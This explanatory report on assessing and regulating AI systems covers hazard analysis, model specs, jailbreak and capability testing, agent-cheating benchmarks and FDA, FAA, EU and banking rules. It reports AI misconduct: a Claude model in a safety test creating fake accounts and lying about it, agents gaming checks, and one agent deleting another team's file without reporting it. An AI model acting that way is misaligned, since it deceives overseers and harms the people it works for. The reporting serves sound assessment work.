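Assessors look for hazards by combining entries from different categories. For instance, the model might copy the old list of medicines, the doctor might sign without noticing, and the patient might go on taking a blood thinner that the hospital had stopped. On Khlaaf's scale, an injury to a few people is "major" and a death is "catastrophic". The assessors also rate how likely the hazard is, choose a remedy, and rate the risk again, repeating until they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

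An ordinary program could remedy this by comparing the medicines in the draft with the final prescription and blocking the signature until somebody resolves any difference. The hospital can specify this part of a good discharge note exactly, even though nobody can specify the whole note completely.

Khlaaf also wants assessors to state what each person is there to do, and lists nine roles for a "human in the loop". One is to correct the system's mistakes, and another is to be accountable for them. A doctor who signs 40 notes in half an hour may be accountable for any mistakes in them, but 45 seconds per note is probably too little time to find them.

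The method still leaves a long list of hazards. Taking one entry from each of Khlaaf's detailed lists of users, vectors, protected characteristics and assets gives 16 × 17 × 19 × 7, or about 36,000, combinations for this one use. Assessors have to decide which deserve attention, and Khlaaf recommends teams with different backgrounds, including policy, law, security and engineering. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* uses operational design domains for a similar purpose in systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk.

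An assessment of one use is only valid while people use the system that way. If the hospital gives doctors a button that drafts a note from a record, the model will mostly stay within its domain. If it adds a chat box, a doctor can ask what dose to prescribe, and the assessment doesn't cover the answer. The method also misses deliberate harm, because someone planning an attack won't carry out a risk assessment.

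### Written accounts of intended behaviour

The developer of a general-purpose model can't assess each of its customers' uses, so some developers have written general descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes what the values mean:

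- Faithfulness to human intent means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- To minimise harm, a model should respect firm safety boundaries and take account of the foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- Honesty and transparency cover what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure about.
- Human agency is people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which the model should strengthen.
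- Care includes attention to everyone affected, respect for professional norms and work that people can rely on.

A "chain of command" settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

This is a very broad, partial specification. An assessor of discharge notes could infer from "care" that the model should point out a missing test result. But the five values don't settle whether a note may leave out a slightly abnormal result to stay on one page, and two doctors might disagree about that.

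Publishing a rule also doesn't show that a model obeys it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Reuters report published in Chinese by 凤凰网 (*OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its constitution that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". But Semafor reports that in a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code, created fake accounts to urge a human developer to add it to a project, and then falsely claimed this had been an innocent mistake. The testers had asked for offensive hacking, so Claude was partly doing its assigned task, but it deceived real people.

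### What did stress tests of these documents find?

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for conflicts and gaps by inventing requests that set two good principles against each other. In one, a manager about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. A model can hardly do as the manager asks and also protect the company from a bad decision.

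The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write a request for each pair, along with two versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, they were left with more than 410,000 requests.

Zhang and colleagues gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed a value) to 6 (strongly favoured it). They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores and counted 1.5 or more as high, which for two models means a gap of at least three points. In a more varied subset of 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

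Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the only detailed document of this kind that was public at the time. Three language models from different companies acted as judges, and an answer failed if at least two of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous:

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five answers passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
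| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative about the Spec. If the Spec is clear and five models answer a request in very different ways, at least one should get it right. When all five fail, the Spec may be impossible to follow. Some failures did involve contradictory rules. For example, OpenAI told its models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid helping with harm, so a model could break a rule whether it answered or refused a researcher's request for risky information.

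The researchers also found that some compliant answers were plainly more useful than others. A user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence from household items. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges rated all these answers as compliant.

The judges often disagreed. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, one judge accepted the resulting outline because everything in it was true. Another rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%.

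On average, any two judges agreed about 72% of the answers. Judges who picked answers to reject at random, at the same overall rate of about 40%, would have agreed about 52%. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A developer could therefore improve its compliance score by changing the judge, with no change to the model.

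These figures don't show how often the Spec fails in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed every request to force a conflict. All five models might also have failed because of a shared fault, even where the Spec was clear. OpenAI has since replaced both the models and the Spec. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec similar in substance to the old one, and objected that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. Such examples would do little to close the gaps Zhang and colleagues found.

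### Does meeting the intent make a system safe?

Khlaaf argues that a model could be unsafe even if it behaved exactly as its developer intended in every conversation. Many AI developers aim for "value alignment", which means that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf considers this a type of requirement, because it describes what somebody wants the system to do. Safety engineers instead ask how the system could harm people, including when it works as intended.

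The hospital might want short discharge notes so that doctors can sign them quickly. A model could write them just as the hospital wanted, and family doctors might then miss warnings that a longer note would have contained. The harm would result from the hospital's intent, which the model had met. Khlaaf fears that developers who treat alignment as safety will never look for hazards like this one.

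But some requirements exist only to prevent harm, such as the rule that the blade must stop within one second. OpenAI likewise included harm minimisation among its five values. Khlaaf answers that developers need a risk assessment however good their intentions, because a system can meet a well-meant specification and still cause harm that nobody considered.

Khlaaf is right about the work that remains, although the two concepts are less distinct than the argument suggests. The one-second rule is useful because engineers had already worked out how the blade could injure someone. Nobody could learn from the instruction "minimise harm" that the hospital's records contain an old list of medicines, so somebody has to discover that before they can write a rule about it.

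When OpenAI asks a model to consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions, it leaves part of this discovery to the model. A capable model might well notice that two lists of medicines disagree and ask the doctor which is right. That would be an advantage over an interlock, which can't detect anything its designers overlooked. But an assessor can't review the model's analysis in advance, and can only test how well the model does in similar cases.

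### Safeguards tied to capabilities

Some dangers depend more on what a model can do than on what its customers want it for. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger exists whether the developer sold it for homework or hospital notes. Developers therefore test for a few dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when they find them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through OpenAI's safety report on its newest models. The report covers biological threats, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, then the safeguards and how well they resist jailbreaks.

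Assessors can evaluate a system with no fixed purpose without a list of its uses. They first need evidence of what the model can do without its safeguards, and then separate evidence of how well the safeguards hold.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided evidence of the first kind in December. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test network called Zero Energy, which resembles a company's. Researchers reviewed the network's security and deliberately left no way in, but both Astra models still solved it. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

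A buyer can check a model's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026 as a public record of safety tests. Gray Swan's attackers got past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards in 2.9% of single attempts, and past those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 6.2%. These rates are low, but an attacker can try again. If attempts succeeded independently, 24 of them would give a 51% chance of at least one success against Astra (1 − 0.971²⁴). Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and some attacks may never work, but the single-attempt rate still understates the risk.

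Capability tests cover only the dangers on the developer's list. The discharge model could be useless to terrorists and hackers and still tell a patient to take the wrong medicine. A weak result can also mean that the model has a capability the testers didn't find the right way to elicit.

### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

Whatever its purpose, an agent should do the task it receives rather than merely appear to. Gray Swan tests this too, in 25 scenarios where an agent can cheat to complete an ordinary task. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios take place in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The 20 models differed enormously:

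| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, agents had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have recorded a success. A human colleague would have understood that "free up space" doesn't mean deleting other people's work, and would probably have thought this too obvious to mention.

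Stating such requirements can reduce violations without eliminating them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises, each under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% with no rule against cheating and 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which named the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Even then, eight models passed some exercises by cheating, and four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

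About three-quarters of the cheating therefore disappeared once the instructions ruled it out. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models also sometimes took actions that the rules explicitly prohibited. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* notes that agents sometimes mention an instruction in their written reasoning and then ignore it.

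Missing requirements and disobeyed requirements need different remedies. Through better requirements gathering, the owner of the shared storage would learn that agents need a rule about other teams' files. If an agent might ignore that rule, the owner needs a control that doesn't depend on the agent's compliance, such as permissions that stop it from deleting anyone else's files.

Cheating also undermines assessors' tests of ability. When no rule forbade it, Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A buyer who looked only at the pass rate would have overestimated the models' skill by more than half.

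Readers could draw broader conclusions from Gray Swan's ranking than its figures support. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences between the best models mean little, although a gap between 4% and 63% is far too large to be explained by error. The scenarios deliberately include shortcuts, so an agent that cheats in half of them won't necessarily cheat in half of its ordinary work. The averages also combine results for unstated and explicit boundaries. A low score isn't evidence of good work, because an agent that did nothing would never cheat.

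Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores more credible, but it also means buyers can't judge whether the scenarios resemble their own work.

### What can a buyer or regulator check?

In comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, Trail of Bits, the security company that published Khlaaf's paper, took the position that assessors can hold developers accountable only for claims that somebody has already specified. On that view, a claim is useful if the buyer knows what result would prove it wrong:

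| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Every medicine in a draft discharge note is on the final prescription | One draft with a medicine that isn't |
| A single attempt to get past the biological safeguards succeeds less than 3% of the time | A higher success rate in a fresh set of attacks |
| The agent cheats in fewer than 1% of runs | A higher rate on tasks with known shortcuts |
| The model follows the Model Spec | An answer that breaks a rule, if judges can agree that it does |

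The first claim is the easiest for the hospital to assess. It can run the model silently for a few months and compare each draft with the prescription. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 drafts without a wrong medicine would rule out an error rate above one in 1,000 for that version of the model on those records. Doctors would still have to read a sample of the drafts for omissions that no program can recognise. Khlaaf's method gives the hospital the most to check because it starts from one use and produces requirements for that use.

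A regulator has a better reason to rely on capability tests. Thousands of companies may use the same model, and a regulator can test whether it helps with weapons or hacking without knowing how each company uses it. The regulator can also repeat the attacks on the safeguards. It would learn very little about discharge notes from these tests, so it would also need evidence from hospitals.

Written accounts of behaviour are the weakest evidence of the three, but they are a good source of questions. A rule may have no test behind it, as with flattery before the GPT-4o update, so a buyer can ask which test covers each rule in such a document. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) makes this somewhat easier by describing the company's fixed tests, its monitoring of models in training and use, and its adversarial audits. It also discusses the risks that results will not carry over to real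 use and that models will recognise when they are being tested.

For a chatbot or agent that will accept any request, user reports can reveal problems that no assessor thought to test for. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. These complaints are unverified, and they can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks went well. A language model sorted them into categories, labelling only 6% as reward hacking and 43% as "other misalignment", which includes problems that the named categories don't describe.

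## How do regulators deal with systems that change after approval?

A hospital that has checked 3,000 discharge notes has evidence about one version of a model. Suppose the maker of the skin-lesion program wants to retrain it every three months, adding lesions that biopsies have recently shown to be dangerous or harmless. Each new version might catch cancers that the last one missed, but the existing test results would apply only to the version it replaced.

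Regulators have three main strategies for products like this:

| Strategy | Where regulators use it | What the maker could do every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze each version | Aviation | Release the new version only after a fresh assessment |
| Approve changes in advance | Medical devices in the United States, high-risk AI in the European Union | Release it if the update follows a plan that was part of the original assessment |
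| Monitor continuously | Banking in the United States and Britain | Release it after internal checks, then watch the results |

In practice, only the medical-device rules and the EU rules would apply to a lesion program, but the strategies are easier to compare on one product. Regulators also combine these strategies. Aviation authorities, for instance, monitor frozen systems in service.

### Freezing each version

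The FAA accepts learned systems on aircraft in principle. It expects its existing rules to be adequate, because they require a system to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failure acceptable, without prescribing how designers build it. A designer may record data in flight and use it to train a new version, but must show that each version is safe before release. If conditions in service move outside the range the designer considered, the FAA would handle this through its existing programme for monitoring conventional systems.

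A learning system changes too often for anyone to assess each version. The FAA sees two ways around this: building protection into the system's surroundings or making safety part of the learning process. It treats both as research topics and thinks learning systems may need new regulations, such as active monitoring or repeated certification.

Freezing a system after approval means that the safety evidence still describes the version people are using. But the maker pays for an assessment of each update, and users keep the old version's known faults while they wait. The FAA acknowledges that the need to assure each update limits how often designers can release one, and it wants methods that require work in proportion to the risk. Because of entanglement, an assessor can't judge how much a retrained network has changed from the amount of new data. The assessor would have to measure the change,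 for instance by counting how many of 10,000 test images get a different answer.

Engineers also need a detailed standard before they can apply the policy. SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting one, which they describe in the presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It is narrower than the roadmap because its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use.

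The draft also limits how critical a model's function may be. Aircraft designers assign each function a design assurance level, the aviation equivalent of an integrity level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. Designers can't use the draft for anything above level C, which corresponds to a "major" failure. This would exclude a runway finder that guided an aircraft to the ground without a backup. SAE International and EUROCAE chose the limit to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

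They treat a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with meeting agreed performance thresholds, so a model is correct if it makes few enough errors in the conditions its designers tested. If those conditions change, the model can stop being correct even though nobody has altered it.

The joint committee began work in 2019. A first ballot on its draft standard ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of how the standard might extend to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, has a target date of June 2027.

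For now, the FAA agrees on methods with companies one project at a time. It admits that uncertainty about which methods it will accept makes it harder to bring products to market. It also wants designers to gain experience on experimental aircraft and small drones, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone.

Aviation's safety record is the best evidence for this caution. The FAA attributes the record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and managing risks in service. But nearly all of this experience comes from systems that people designed line by line, so it can't show how well the same approach works for trained models.

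### Approving changes before they happen

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. A maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). The law firm thinks this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) reports that the FDA published its guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

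FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lists three things that a plan should contain. For the lesion program, they might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the maker might write |
|---|---|
| The planned modifications | Retraining every three months on newly biopsied lesions, with the same kind of camera and the same two answers, "urgent" and "routine" |
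| The method for developing, validating and introducing them | Which clinics supply images, who checks the labels, what a new version must score, and how clinics return to the old version |
| An assessment of their impact | The new version may find more common cancers but miss more rare ones, so the maker tests rare types separately |

A plan covers only the changes it describes. If the maker later wants the program to accept photographs from patients' phones, and the plan doesn't mention phones, the FDA may require another application. A plan also can't change a device's intended use, so the maker couldn't use one to turn a program that sorts lesions for a doctor into one that tells patients they are healthy.

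A regulator who approves a plan for changes, rather than a single version, is accepting the claim that any version that passes the agreed tests will be good enough. The choice of tests therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update passed its tests because none of them measured flattery. Similarly, a program that assesses skin lesions could get worse on dark skin and still pass if the plan had no separate pass mark for dark skin.

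The plan also needs enough test cases. Suppose the maker runs the old and new versions on the same *n* dangerous lesions, and the two versions disagree about a share *d* of them. Let δ be the smallest loss of accuracy that the plan treats as unacceptable. The test should have at most a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by δ, and an 80% chance of passing one that is as good as the old version. It then needs roughly

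n = 6.2 × d / δ²

If the versions disagree about 4% of dangerous lesions and the plan allows a loss of up to three percentage points, the maker needs about 280 dangerous lesions for the test. If the plan allows a loss of only one point, it needs about 2,500, which would mean collecting 125,000 photographs if one photographed lesion in 50 is dangerous. The maker also needs fresh lesions each quarter, because versions that developers chose for their scores on an old test set may have scored well by chance.

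If each quarterly version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the one before, the share of dangerous lesions that the program finds could fall from 95% to 87% in two years without any version failing its test. The maker can prevent this by comparing every version with the one that the FDA originally reviewed. Even then, each test may have a 5% chance of passing a version that is just bad enough to deserve rejection. If 12 versions in a row were that bad, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed.

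The maker does more work before the first approval but can then correct faults sooner. The FDA reviews the plan once, so patients depend more on the maker's honesty and skill afterwards. A plan also helps only with changes that someone anticipated. In early 2020, the developers of a hospital's sepsis model could not have written a plan for a disease that doctors had just discovered.

### How much change does the EU allow?

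The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to many more products and extends it to learning systems. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Providers do this themselves for most high-risk systems that aren't part of another product. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the existing customer just keeps using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page.

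Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128 of the Act gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

As an exception, changes to the algorithm and performance of a system that continues to learn after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, included them in the technical documentation and had them assessed at the start.

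The lesion program stays fixed between releases, so it isn't strictly a learning system, and the European Commission text describes the exception as covering systems that adapt automatically. But the definition in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes of any kind, so the maker could probably retrain every quarter without a new assessment if the first assessment included the retraining plan. Without such a plan, the need for a new assessment would depend on whether the retrained version still complied, which the maker could find out only by testing it.

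Nobody can predict every answer a learning system will give, so the provider has to determine the changes another way. It could specify, for example, which data the system may learn from, how far its accuracy may fall, and when it must stop learning. These limits are another partial specification, because they restrict how much the system may change but don't specify what it learns.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when one company builds a product on another's model and the model changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper from the think tank CERRE, discusses substantial modification together with this supply chain. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series the paper belongs to.

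Article 15(4) requires providers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The lesion program would face this problem with quarterly retraining. Clinics mostly biopsy the lesions it labels urgent, so the new training data would contain few of the cancers it had labeled routine. The maker could partly correct this by asking dermatologists to examine a random sample of the "routine" lesions.

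As written, the Act is more permissive than the aviation draft, which excludes all systems that learn in use, regardless of any plan their designers have. But the Act covers uses from surgery to exam scoring, and errors in exam scoring are easier to correct than those that cause a plane crash.

Nobody yet has to comply with these duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. Leaseurope's *New application dates* (2026), from a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates:

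| High-risk system | Duties apply from | Example from the European Commission's *AI Act* overview |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 December 2027 | Credit scoring that can deny someone a loan |
| Embedded in a product | 2 August 2028 | AI in robot-assisted surgery |

Evidence about whether the EU's rules prevent harm is therefore at least a year away.

### Monitoring in place of approval

Under the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, a bank decides for itself when a changed model is fit for use. It compares the model's outputs with what later happened and looks for changes in its customers, products and markets that could make the model less reliable. If the results differ too much from what the bank expected, it considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

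How rigorously a bank should examine a model depends on what is at stake. It may do little more than monitor a model that affects few decisions, but should examine one that drives a large loan portfolio much more rigorously. A bank that urgently needs a model can use it before validation if it takes more care, for instance by limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts who have enough authority to get a model changed.

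The 2026 version of banking regulators' guidance on model risk management dropped the expectation of a yearly review, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, an analysis by the consultancy Patomak. The guidance isn't binding, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

British supervisors say more about models that change. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The regulator's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarified that banks need not follow the principles to get that permission, but left the policy unchanged.

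The principles cover "dynamic models", which adapt or recalibrate in response to new inputs. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to test such a model when its accumulated changes are material, even if no single change is. The bank compares the outputs from before and after the changes with actual outcomes. It should also have thresholds for acceptable performance and procedures for restricting a model that falls below them. This deals with the slow decline from 95% to 87% that testing each update only against the previous one would miss.

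The maker of the lesion program could release a new version every quarter after its own checks, and compare the program's answers with later diagnoses. The maker could correct faults quickly if the diagnoses arrived quickly, but many would not. A patient whose cancer the program classified as routine might return a year later, by which time the maker would have replaced that version four times. Similarly, if a bank replaces its model every quarter but judges a loan by whether the borrower keeps up payments for a year, it gets the full results for each model long after it has stopped using it.

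Monitoring also reveals some errors much better than others. The clinic soon learns about false alarms because it biopsies the lesions the program flags, but it learns about missed cancers only if somebody looks for them. If one in 1,000 lesions labeled "routine" were dangerous, doctors would have to examine 3,000 routine lesions to have a 95% chance of finding a dangerous one.

Monitoring suits banks partly because they lose money when their own models fail. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Unpaid loans show up in a bank's accounts, but a bank that wrongly refuses a loan never finds out that the applicant would have repaid it. The applicant bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal, which helps to explain why the EU treats credit scoring as high-risk.

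The US guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that banks must now sort out many of the problems themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to issue a request for information about banks' use of such systems. Such a request imposes no new rules, as The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* points out. The British principles have no equivalent exclusion because they apply to models that inform business decisions, regardless of technology.

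Outside banking, American organisations can turn to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An appendix lists ways in which the risks of AI differ from those of ordinary software. Several of them concern change:

- Training data may not represent the place where people use the system, or may go out of date.
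- Changes during training, whether deliberate or not, may fundamentally alter a system's performance.
- Systems may need maintenance more often, because the data or the relationships in them drift.
- Developers may find it hard to decide what to test, and standards for testing are less mature.

A maker who followed NIST's framework would know to check whether the patients had changed since training. But NIST doesn't set an acceptable rate of missed lesions, and nobody has to approve the rate the maker chooses. The FAA suggests that aviation could use NIST's work on standards while keeping its own approval process.

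People noticed the problems with the GPT-4o update, Michigan's sepsis alerts and Claude Code within days or weeks, but only after the systems had affected them. But a patient with an undetected cancer has no reason to report a problem until much later.

### Is it worse to wait or to release?

Makers of learned systems can argue that re-approval harms people by delaying fixes. If the old version misses a patient's cancer in March, a better version approved in September doesn't help that patient. The objection to monitoring is that it finds harm only after it has happened, so it uses patients as test subjects. Both objections are correct, and which matters more depends on a few quantities that can be estimated at least roughly.

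Let *q* be the chance that an update makes the program worse. A good update prevents *g* missed cancers a month, and checking it delays its release by *D* months. A bad update causes *h* extra missed cancers a month until somebody notices, *M* months later. If the checks catch a share *c* of bad updates, then compared with a perfect system that released every good update at once and no bad ones, the expected number of additional missed cancers is

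(1 − q) × g × D + q × (1 − c) × h × M

Suppose that one update in ten is bad, that a good one prevents 10 missed cancers a month, and that a bad one causes 50. (All of these figures are invented.) The strategies then compare as follows:

| What the maker does with an update | Delay | Bad updates caught first | Missed cancers if people notice harm after 2 months | Missed cancers if they notice after 12 months |
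|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old version for a year | 12 months | All | 108 | 108 |
| Waits for a full assessment | 6 months | All | 54 | 54 |
| Follows a plan approved in advance | 1 month | 80% | 11 | 21 |
| Releases it at once and monitors | None | None | 10 | 60 |

If people notice harm within two months, immediate release does slightly better than the plan, and a full assessment loses more lives than it saves. If they notice only after a year, only keeping the old version is worse than immediate release. The plan does well in both cases, but only because its tests catch most bad updates. If the tests caught just 10%, the plan would lead to 63 missed cancers in the last column, more than immediate release.

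The comparison makes the full assessment look better than it is by assuming that it catches every bad update, which no assessor can promise without a complete specification. It also leaves out cost, and four full assessments a year might be so expensive that a small company would stop improving the program.

In aviation, a bad update could cause a crash that kills hundreds of people before anyone notices a trend, so *h* is far larger and few delays would do as much harm. The aviation draft's limits on critical functions therefore make sense. For a program that recommends films, *h* is close to zero and hardly any check is worth delaying an update for.

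A maker can also reduce the harm from a bad update by releasing it to a few clinics first. How much this helps depends on why the harm takes time to notice. If missed cancers take a year to come to light, releasing a bad update to one clinic in 20 would lead to about 30 extra missed cancers instead of 600, though a good update would reach the other clinics a year later. But if the delay comes from needing many cases to detect a difference, one clinic in 20 would take about 20 times as long to collect enough, and roughly as many patients would be harmed before anyone could tell as in a full release.
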